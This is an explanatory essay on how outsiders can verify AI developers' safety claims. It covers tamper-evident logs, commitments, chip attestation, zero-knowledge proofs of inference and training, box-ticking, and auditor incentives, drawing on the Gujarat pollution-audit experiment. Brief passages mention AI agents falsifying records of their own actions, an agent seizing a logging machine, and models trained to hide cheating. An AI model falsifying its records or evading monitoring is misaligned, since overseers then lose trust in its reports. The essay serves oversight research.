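A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Nobody can work back from a hash to the file either, except by guessing what the file contains.

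In a hash chain, the company calculates each entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous hash, so a change to an old entry affects every hash after it. A toy version is simple enough to check by hand. Each entry in the release log below contains one number. To get its hash, multiply the previous hash by 37, add the number, and keep the last three digits. (The first entry starts from 0.)

| Entry | Original hash | Hash if someone changes the 2 to 0 |
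|---|---|---|
| Staff finish 40 safety tests | 040 | 040 |
| The results go to 5 analysts | 485 | 485 |
| The safety team approves the release with 2 objections unresolved | 947 | 945 |
| The company releases version 6 | 045 | 971 |

Suppose a manager later changes the approval to mention 0 unresolved objections. The third hash should then be 945, so the 947 in the log reveals the change. If the manager corrects that hash too, the fourth hash no longer matches.

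This toy function is too weak for real use because it has only 1,000 possible hashes, so a cheat could easily find another edit that produces the right one. SHA-256 makes that search infeasible, but the manager could still recalculate every hash after the edit to make the altered log consistent. Only someone who had written down 045 at the time could tell that the log had changed.

The company therefore has to send its latest hash to outsiders, for example by emailing an auditor and a regulator every hour. The hash doesn't disclose the log entries, so the company can share it without revealing trade secrets. In the 1990s, a company called Surety began printing hashes of its customers' records in The New York Times, where nobody could alter them afterwards. The manager can still rewrite entries logged since the last hash was sent, which is a reason to send hashes often.

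To check an old entry in a chain, a reviewer has to work through every later one. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With four entries, the company hashes each entry, combines the first two hashes and the last two, and then combines the two results into a single root hash, which it lodges with outsiders. To prove that the third entry, the approval, is in the log, the company gives the reviewer the approval, the hash of the fourth entry, and the combined hash of the first two. The reviewer recalculates the root and checks that it matches the one the company lodged.

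That proof takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A proof for a log of 1,048,576 entries (2<sup>20</sup>) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020), which formally defines logs of this kind, sets such slow growth as a goal for both proof size and checking time. A reviewer can thus check one approval on a laptop without seeing the rest of a confidential log.

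### Certificate Transparency

The web already relies on logs like these. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it checks a certificate from an organisation called a certificate authority, which vouches for the site's identity. If an authority is careless or hacked, criminals can obtain a false certificate and impersonate the bank. In 2011, hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites.

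Google then proposed a system called Certificate Transparency. *Certificate Transparency with Enhancements and Short Proofs* (2017) describes how log operators keep every certificate in a Merkle tree and how website owners can use services called monitors to check which certificates exist in their names. A bank that finds one it never requested can ask the authority to cancel it.

A dishonest log operator could show one version of the log to the bank and another to the criminals' victims, which researchers call a split view. Each version would pass every check, and *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017) points out that proofs have limited value if everybody sees a different log. People can detect a split view by comparing the root hashes they have received, a process known as gossip. If they received the hashes at different times, the operator also has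 to supply consistency proofs, described in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs* (2015), which show that the longer log still contains all of the shorter one.

An AI company could also attempt a split view by sending one root hash to its auditor and a different one to a regulator. To detect this, the auditor and the regulator would have to compare hashes, which takes seconds but only happens if someone is responsible for doing it.

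Certificate Transparency also gives authorities a strong reason to log everything. *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) explains that browsers are meant to reject any certificate that hasn't been publicly logged, so a false certificate would be useless if it were left out of the log. An AI developer whose release software enforces the safety team's veto could copy this by making the software accept only logged approvals. Employees could monitor the log, as the bank does. If the head of the safety team received an alert whenever an approval appeared in her name, she would notice one that she hadn't given.

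The comparison works less well for other events. A bank knows which certificates it has requested, but no outsider knows how many safety meetings an AI company should have held last month or how many alarming results its staff have seen.

### Fixing the criteria before the results

A company can also use a hash to make a commitment, which fixes the contents of a document without revealing them. Suppose it decides on March 1 that a score above 60 percent on a biology test crosses a danger threshold. It records the threshold in a document, adds a long random number, hashes the two together, and sends the hash to a reviewer. In April, the model scores 66 percent. The company then has to give the reviewer the document and the random number, and the reviewer hashes them again. If anyone had raised the threshold in the document to 70 percent, the hashes would not match.

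Without the random number, a reviewer who knew the wording could guess the figure in the sentence by hashing the sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and seeing which one matched.

A company can commit to a test threshold by sending a reviewer a hash of it. This takes almost no computation, however large the model is, and depends only on a sound hash function and a reviewer who keeps the hash. But it doesn't show that the company hadn't already run the test before making the commitment. The company could also send five commitments with five different thresholds and later reveal only the most convenient one. The reviewer can prevent this by accepting only one commitment per test or by insisting on seeing all five thresholds.

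The same method can prevent a developer from training a model on the test questions. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the questions. If the developer then trained the model on them, the weights would change and no longer match the commitment.

### What a chip can attest

Hardware attestation can show that a company ran the test it describes, which neither a log nor a commitment can do. Some chips contain a secret signing key that even the chip's owner can't extract. When a program starts, the chip hashes it and signs a statement containing the hash. An outsider can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the program they expected.

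*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to safety tests. As in OpenMined's pilot, the auditor and the developer load encrypted material into a secure enclave. The enclave runs the test, signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, code and questions to the result, and publishes the statement in a transparency log. Customers who later use the model in another enclave can receive a signed statement that their answer came from the model that achieved that result.

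The attestation proves that particular code, run on a particular model and set of questions, produced a particular score, but not that the code was any good. A program that printed "passed" whatever the model did would get an equally valid signature, so an independent expert has to read the code first.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (weights). It used ordinary processors because the enclave did not support GPUs, the specialised chips that normally run AI models. Running the test in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much as running it on the same kind of processor without one. It cost about 48 times as much as using a GPU, at $5.80 against $0.12 for every 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). The prototype processed fewer than two tokens a second, while the GPU processed 202. Schnabl and colleagues think enclaves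 on GPUs could cut the overhead to as little as five times, but they have not tested this.

Everyone involved also has to trust the chip's maker or the cloud company that provides the enclave. In the prototype this was Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so a review of Claude would need another provider. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several companies' hardware and letting readers choose which attestation to believe. That makes a false result harder to pass off but leaks more likely, since a flaw in any one enclave could expose the model or the questions. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware, and an AI developer may have the machines in its own building.

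### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement is usually that the model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a certain prompt. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a developer can prove this while keeping the model's weights and training data hidden.

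An outsider can check some huge calculations without repeating them. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that matrix A times matrix B equals matrix C, and each has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way would take a trillion multiplications of individual numbers.

In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check whether multiplying two matrices, A and B, gives C. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, the checker picks a random list of 10,000 numbers, x, multiplies B by x, and multiplies A by the result. The checker then multiplies C by x and sees whether the two answers agree. This takes 300 million multiplications, about 3,300 times fewer than multiplying A by B the standard way. If C contains even one wrong number, and each number in x is picked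 from two billion possible values, the chance that the answers still agree is at most one in two billion. The company must commit to C before it learns x, since it could otherwise choose an error that x would not reveal.

Modern proof systems use more elaborate random checks, which also cover the model's other operations and can keep the matrices hidden. Checking such a proof is fairly quick, but producing one takes far more computation than running the model.

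*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use zero-knowledge proofs to tie test results to hidden weights across many kinds of model. Its longest proof took about 46 minutes and covered a single token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters. *DiFR* (2025) cited a proving time of about 13 minutes per token for a model with 13 billion parameters, plus 16 minutes to commit to the weights.

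Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from that model. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, so 1,000 tokens would take about nine seconds.

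FlashProve is fast enough for some real safety tests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that checking one proof takes about 17 seconds. For a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens each, one GPU could produce the proofs in about 2.6 hours, and an ordinary computer could check them in under five hours. In its main benchmark, FlashProve proved only one token per request, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer.

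The tests that matter most for frontier models are often much longer. An AI agent that spends hours trying to break into a network may read and write millions of tokens, while FlashProve's limit is 1,024 at a time. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, including every token of the reply and any random sampling. But Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a developer's secret weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

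FlashProve and Sable also prove the behaviour of a slightly different model from the original. AI models normally calculate with rounded decimals, and the results can vary with the hardware, so both systems use versions that work in whole numbers. Sable's version of one model chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies from ordinary Llama software matched the first choice of FlashProve's version at every token. A developer would probably have to serve the whole-number version to customers for a proof to apply to its product.

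Even then, the customer needs a trustworthy fingerprint to compare with the proof, and Ticong notes that it should come from someone other than the service under test. An auditor who had examined the model could publish the fingerprint, and outside testers could then confirm that customers were getting that model. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services. Its researchers have formally proved the protocol's security properties, but according to Help Net Security, they don't promise that the running code matches the protocol.

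*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method that checks only part of the calculation. The company puts the model's intermediate results into a Merkle tree and reveals a small selection for inspection. Committing to all the results took 5.8 milliseconds, whereas a full proof with an older system took 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. However, the customer sees some of the weights, and the revealed values cover only a path through the model.

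### Proofs about training

A proof of training would show that a model came from certain data by a certain method. It could help answer Apollo Research's question of whether training had rewarded a model for deception, but it takes much more computation than a proof about one answer. A full proof has to cover every step of training, and a large run has many thousands. In each step, the model produces answers, and the software works backwards to find which weights to adjust and then adjusts them.

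*zkDL* (2023) proved each training step in under a second, but for a network with only 10 million parameters. Liang and colleagues cite a later system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes per step for the image-recognition network VGG-11. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

Researchers have made more progress with fine-tuning, in which a developer adjusts an existing model. If the developer freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on, it has much less to prove. *VeriLoRA* (2025) used this approach with models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) also links the proof to a record of where the data came from. Its method takes about 17 to 31 seconds per step, or two to four days for 10,000 steps.

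Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by leaving the training out of their proof. Although they present their system as a proof of training, it proves only how well the finished model does on the auditor's questions. A developer that only taught its model to hide its cheating could therefore produce as good a proof as one that fixed the cause.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Measured cost |
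|---|---|---|---|
| Schnabl and colleagues (attestation) | This test code gave this score on this model | 8 billion parameters | About 48 times the price of a GPU |
| South and colleagues | A hidden model gave these answers on a test | About 1 million parameters (250,000 for a language model) | 46 minutes per language-model token |
| FlashProve | A hidden model would choose this token next | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them in use for each token | 72 to 94 times normal GPU use, according to Help Net Security |
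| Sable | A public model produced this whole reply | 32 billion parameters | 41 to 50 times as long as producing the reply |
| zkLLMPoT | A hidden model reached this score on the auditor's questions | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds, for the main operations only |
| *zkDL* | A training step followed the declared method | 10 million parameters | Under a second per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | Training of a small add-on followed the declared method | 13 billion parameters | 249 seconds |

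A proof of how much computing a training run used would be more modest, but it might be useful sooner. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a meeting on AI verification, reports that groups at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab are working on ways to produce one. A reviewer could enter the proven figure in the company's compute accounts without learning how the model works.

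### Which parts of a safety review can these tools reach?

Most promises in a safety framework concern people, and the tools record only what computers do. Take the claim that the safety team reviewed the test results before a release:

| Part of the claim | Can the tools prove it? |
|---|---|
| Staff ran these tests on this version of the model | Yes, if the tests ran in an enclave or the company can produce a proof |
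| The results existed before the release | Yes, if an outsider already held a hash of them |
| The team received the results | Partly. A log can show that someone opened the file from a team member's account |
| The team received all the results | Only if staff had no way to run a test without logging it |
| The team considered them seriously | No |
| The team could have stopped the release | Partly. Attestation can show that the release software requires the team's signature, but not whether managers would pressure the team to sign |

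A tamper-evident log can show that an entry hasn't been changed, even if the entry was false from the start. If Anthropic had given ten regulators a hash of its mistaken instructions for the hacking tests, all ten could have confirmed that nobody had altered the instructions, but the instructions would still have been wrong about internet access.

A log also does little about forms that staff sign out of habit. In the earlier checklist example, staff signed after 70 percent of skipped reviews, and a signed form raised the reviewer's confidence from 80 to 85 percent. Suppose that for 20 percent of skipped reviews, staff had backdated the form after the reviewer asked for it. A log with regularly lodged hashes would expose the backdating and cut the rate of false forms from 70 to 50 percent of skipped reviews. A signed form would then raise the reviewer's confidence to 89 percent, but the log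 would not expose the remaining false forms.

A hash chain, like numbered incident files, can reveal that an entry was deleted, but not that staff never logged an event.

### Making false and missing entries harder

One response is to have the computer that runs a safety test automatically log the model's hash, the time and the score. It should make the first entry when the test starts, so that a test is still recorded if staff abandon it after a bad result. A reviewer could then ask why, for example, five tests began but only one appears in the report.

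Automatic records would also help when an AI system being tested might falsify records of its own actions, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident. A separate machine could log each action as it happened and send hashes outside the company every few minutes. An agent that later took control of that machine could rewrite the log, but not the hashes that outsiders already held.

Automatic capture works much less well for what people do. A record that an analyst had the results open for two hours is consistent with a careful review, but also with the analyst being away from the desk. Recording every keystroke or meeting would give reviewers more evidence, but it would greatly reduce staff privacy and give staff another reason to talk where they aren't recorded.

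A company can also require several people to sign an important entry. If each of three signatories would approve a false entry 20 percent of the time, and they decide independently, all three would approve it 0.8 percent of the time. If all three depend on the same manager for promotion, the figure could be close to 20 percent, so it helps if one of them works outside the company. For example, an outside tester could sign a hash of the report it sent to the safety team, which would stop the company from later substituting a milder version.

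Signatories could also get receipts. In Certificate Transparency, the log operator returns a signed promise to add a new certificate within a set time. If the certificate never appears, whoever holds the promise can prove that the operator broke it. An AI company's log could give the same kind of receipt to an employee who files an objection to a release. If a manager kept the objection out of the log, the employee would have evidence that didn't depend on anyone's memory, though she would have to be willing to show it to someone.

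Chips could still measure some of the work that staff don't log. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) observes that inspectors at a data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted calculations from prohibited ones, so measurements have to be taken while the chips are running. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that could produce trustworthy measurements of a job's size or running time while protecting the owner's privacy. Such measurements would make compute accounting more precise.

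*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examines limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips, to prevent some undeclared work instead of recording it. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so the limit would make them much harder while still allowing smaller jobs.

Chip-level measures would need help from chip makers, and a reviewer would have to trust both the makers and the meters. Many existing chips would need new software or replacement. The meters also wouldn't record most of what a compliance reviewer wants to know, such as whether a manager overruled a safety team in a phone call.

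## Does demanding checkable processes produce paperwork instead of safety?

A reviewer can confirm in minutes that a safety meeting took place, but may need weeks to find out whether it made any difference. If companies know this, they may put their effort into holding and recording meetings. The result is paper compliance, or box-ticking, in which a company meets a requirement in its documents without achieving the requirement's purpose.

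Demanding checkable processes may produce paperwork instead of safety because reviewers tend to check whatever is easiest to see, which Brundage and colleagues warn can happen without anyone intending it. Companies then invest in what reviewers check, because a missing form can lead to a bad report. Since safety staff have limited time, they have less of it for work that nobody checks.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed that if an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, strong rewards for those tasks draw effort away from the others. At an AI developer, strongly rewarding staff for completing every test in the safety framework might lead them to spend less effort exploring a new model for dangers that nobody has thought to list.

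The accounting scholar Michael Power described a similar pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997). In Britain, auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for controlling its own work, because the system produces records even when the work may not. Organisations respond by making themselves easy to audit. Some have separate staff produce the documents while everyone else carries on as before. In others, people begin to judge their own work by what auditors count. The second outcome could do more damage at an AI company, because safety researchers might stop pursuing questions that don't fit the audit.

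### Procedures that people follow to no effect

A reviewer can at least find out when staff skip a procedure. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that a different problem has become more common and more serious, in which staff faithfully follow a procedure that doesn't serve its goal. This happens where people can't easily tell whether an activity achieves its purpose. Organisations try to compensate by monitoring and evaluating more, which makes them more complicated, keeps them constantly reforming, and often diverts resources from their main goals.

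Suppose a safety framework requires a company to hold quarterly reviews of its threat models, which describe how attackers might misuse its AI. Six employees each spend 12 hours a quarter preparing for the review, attending it and writing it up, for a total of 288 hours a year, or about seven working weeks. After three years, the company has held all 12 reviews on time, with full attendance and detailed minutes. A compliance reviewer would have to pass the company, even though none of the reviews has changed a test, a safeguard or a release.

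The meeting may change nothing because it takes place after the testers have settled their plans, or because it updates a document they never read. The threat models may also have been right all along. If a useful review would change something one time in four, four reviews in a row would have a 32 percent chance of changing nothing, but 12 in a row would have only a 3 percent chance. A reviewer should therefore conclude little from one year without changes, but be suspicious after three.

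The harm from the useless review depends on what the six employees would have done instead. If they would have spent those seven weeks trying to break the model's safeguards, the requirement has made the company less safe while improving its record. If they would have worked on a product feature, the requirement has cost some money but done little harm to safety.

In *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that getting organisations to follow a rule can make them less likely to achieve its goal. His examples are voluntary standards for products such as timber, fish and coffee. Outsiders can't easily see how a distant supplier behaves, so whoever writes the standard needs concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives to prevent cheating. But uniform rules suit complicated and varied problems badly, and they leave people little room for judgment. Some of the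 studies Wijen cites find that such standards bring benefits, while others find no benefit or even a negative relationship. His paper gives theoretical reasons why the trade-off might exist but doesn't measure it.

A 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools may be one example. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, by the US digital rights group CDT, says the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. CDT also warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

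### The incentive to promise little

A company has a further reason to care about appearances if the law punishes it for breaking its own safety framework. Suppose one company promises ten outside tests before each major release and completes nine. Another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate" and does none. Only the first company has broken its promise, although its model is much better tested.

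Josephine Schwab, an AI governance researcher, argues in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* that New York's RAISE Act creates this kind of incentive. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors, but the Act doesn't require the developer to use any, or set standards for those it chooses. A company could therefore satisfy the law whether its evaluators were rigorous or superficial. Schwab concludes that the Act will reward frameworks that minimise the risk of a finding against the company, which is different from minimising the risk of a catastrophe.

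The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so no one can yet see how developers will respond. But California's SB 53, which also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, has applied since January 1, 2026. Anthropic's rewritten framework, which dropped the company's earlier rule on pausing training, took effect less than eight weeks later.

The timing fits Schwab's argument but is weak evidence for it. Anthropic attributed the change to competition from less careful developers, and it had already loosened its testing schedule in 2024, before either law existed. Its current framework also makes some easily checked promises, such as those about publishing and sharing its risk reports.

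But those promises mostly concern documents, whereas the old pause rule would have constrained a decision about training. A company might replace the rule with such promises to look accountable while keeping its freedom to act, or because it sincerely believed the rule was a mistake. A better test would compare how many specific promises developers make before and after the RAISE Act takes effect, and check whether the number changes in the same way among developers too small for the Act to cover.

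The main counter-argument is that companies also gain from making strong promises. When Anthropic's chief executive pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive promised to do the same. Customers may reward such promises too. Wijen reports that certified products had won about half of the British market for sustainably logged wood and fair-trade bananas, although no law required certification. Firms adopt these standards to sell more, to protect their reputations, or because their managers believe in them. Staff who joined an AI company because they care about safety may also object, or leave, if it weakens its commitments.

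These rewards have limits. Some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, focus little on selling products, so Brundage and colleagues doubt that customers can discipline the whole industry. Customers also hear a company's promise long before they can check whether the company kept it. OpenAI's first agreements with embedded evaluators gave them less access than its chief executive had pledged, but OpenAI had already received favourable headlines for the pledge.

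Schwab proposes requiring adequacy reviews as well as compliance reviews. She also wants outsiders to repeat the developer's capability tests and try to break its safeguards. A company would then gain much less by promising little, because a reviewer could find the promise itself inadequate. Schwab considers adequacy reviews the most important part of her proposal and, without an agreed standard, the hardest to carry out.

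### What audits cost

The table compares Brundage and colleagues' rough cost estimates for the four assurance levels with the annual budgets of two hypothetical developers, taking "several million" to mean $4 million.

| Level | Estimated cost | Share of a $20 million budget | Share of a $20 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000 to $600,000 per audit | 1.5 to 3% | 0.0015 to 0.003% |
| 2 | $1 million or more per audit | 5% or more | 0.005% or more |
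| 3 and 4 | Several million dollars a year | About 20% | About 0.02% |

Audits also take up staff time. If two employees spend half their time for four months finding records and answering questions, the company loses four months of one person's work. That is 5 percent of a 20-person company's staff time over that period, and 0.025 percent for a company of 4,000.

The largest developers can afford even the most expensive audits, but a small developer might struggle to pay for a single audit at level 2. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some startups might abandon a product because they couldn't manage even a basic audit. If that happened often, audits would protect large companies from competition.

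Lawmakers can exempt small companies. SB 53, for example, applies its framework requirements only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. But a company's revenue doesn't show how dangerous its model is. A well-funded startup with no customers could train a very capable model and still fall below the threshold. A rule based on capability would cover that startup, but someone would first have to test the model to find out whether the rule applied.

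Requiring too many audits too soon could also produce more paperwork. If a law required 50 audits a year and qualified auditors could do only 20 properly, they would have to rush or less qualified firms would do the rest. Brundage and colleagues expect that demand exceeding supply would encourage auditors to cut corners. The best auditors might avoid the riskiest systems, because a lawsuit from a developer could cost them far more than the fee.

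### The Gujarat experiment

It matters who pays the auditor, as well as how much. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In 1996, the state's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which each plant chose and paid.

The scheme had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed specialist degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any firm that filed an inaccurate report. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer that auditors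 often didn't take all the readings they reported.

They tested a different system in a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. It covered 473 plants, about half of which stayed under the old rules. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
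- Independent engineers returned without warning to check a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits wrongly showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59 percent of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but standard audits cited only 7 percent for doing so.

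The new system reduced false passes by 80 percent. The improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest firms, because audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one. The plants also cut pollution by 28 percent, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that several of the researchers belong to. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

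Because the researchers introduced the changes together, they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. A plant could get around a fixed fee by secretly paying the auditor more, unless someone rechecked the readings. Rechecks would do less good if plants could still choose their auditors, because auditors known for leniency would still attract business.

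An audit also has to lead to action. Manufacturers asked the courts to scrap the old scheme, partly because the regulator had never acted on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). In 2010, the High Court kept the scheme and ordered the regulator to use the reports instead of letting them "collect dust".

Gujarat adopted part of the new system across the state in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a report by one of the experiment's funders, found that officials were still examining the audit reports instead of sending anyone to recheck readings at the plants. The state had adopted the two changes that software could handle but not the one that required factory visits. If honest reporting depended on the rechecks, the statewide scheme may work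 much less well than the experiment did.

### Who should pay AI auditors?

AI developers can choose their reviewers, as Gujarat's plants did, and sometimes pay them. A reviewer who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it for access to future models, so changing who pays would remove only part of the conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

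| Who would pay | Attraction | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | They lose money if they underestimate a risk | They may ignore disasters too large or uncertain to insure |
| A fund run by a regulator | The developer can't withhold payment | Politicians may influence the regulator |
| Business customers | They want the products they use to be safe | They have less reason to care about models used only inside the developer |
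| The industry, through a levy | Every developer contributes | Developers may jointly prefer lenient auditors |

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose a version of the levy in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a common fund, or roughly $10 million to $50 million a year. They say this is similar to what large US companies pay their financial auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Even $10 million should cover continuous review at one company, if Brundage and colleagues' estimates are roughly right.

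Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period. Rotation may help, but Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports. An auditor who had to leave one plant could still use a reputation for leniency to get hired by another. Random assignment would remove that advantage, though qualified AI reviewers are so scarce that there might be only two or three to choose from.

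Another safeguard limits the share of its income an auditor can earn from one client. Limits in other fields are typically 10 or 15 percent. An auditor whose only income was equal fees from AI developers would need at least seven of them as clients to stay under 15 percent, which may be more than the frontier industry can provide. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, unless auditors also take on other kinds of work.

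The closest equivalent to Gujarat's rechecks would be for a second auditor with the same access to repeat part of an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest this as a way for an oversight body to inspect auditors' work. Repeating an audit would work better for safety tests than for judgments about people, because employees may give the second auditor the same answers they gave the first. Pollution is easier to recheck than either, since an engineer can measure the smoke again.

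### What the remedies give up

Reviewers can reduce box-ticking by testing whether a procedure works. In the threat-model example, a reviewer could send the quarterly meeting a realistic account of a new kind of attack and see whether the testers changed their plans. If they didn't, the reviewer would have to decide whether they had a good reason. Two reviewers could easily disagree about that, whereas they would almost certainly agree on whether the meeting took place.

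Surprise checks make it harder for a company to tidy its records before a review. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at their highest assurance level, but a company could agree to a smaller version now. For example, each release could have a one in five chance of being selected for inspection, and the reviewer would ask to see a selected release's test results the same day. If the company made the same mistake in five releases, the reviewer would have a 67 percent chance of inspecting at least one of them.

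But the reviewer would see only what staff could find that day, and a missing record might mean only that someone was on holiday. Surprise checks can also be an inefficient way to change behaviour. A grant summary on Grantome, a database of research funding, describes a related study of pollution inspections, which found that the regulator had to inspect and threaten many more plants to get a few to clean up.

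Reviewers could also have more discretion to widen their scope, since a company can meet the wording of a narrow commitment without examining a serious risk. Brundage and colleagues favour this, but recognise that flexible standards encourage companies to shop around for a favourable opinion. If each reviewer independently has a 30 percent chance of passing a company with weak safeguards, such a company could quietly try three reviewers, publish the best result, and have a 66 percent chance of passing. Assigning one reviewer at random would keep the chance at 30 percent, but readers still couldn't be sure that another reviewer would have reached the same verdict.

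Companies could also retire controls that achieve nothing, which would free staff for more useful work. But it is hard to tell a useless control from one that is rarely needed. A control that catches a serious problem once every ten years, on average, has about a 73 percent chance of catching nothing in a given three-year period. The company also has a reason to call an inconvenient control useless, so it should need the reviewer's agreement before dropping one. If the two agreed to end the quarterly threat-model review, six people would save a combined seven weeks a year. However, the reviewer would lose the dated minutes and would have to ask staff whether anyone was still looking for new threats.
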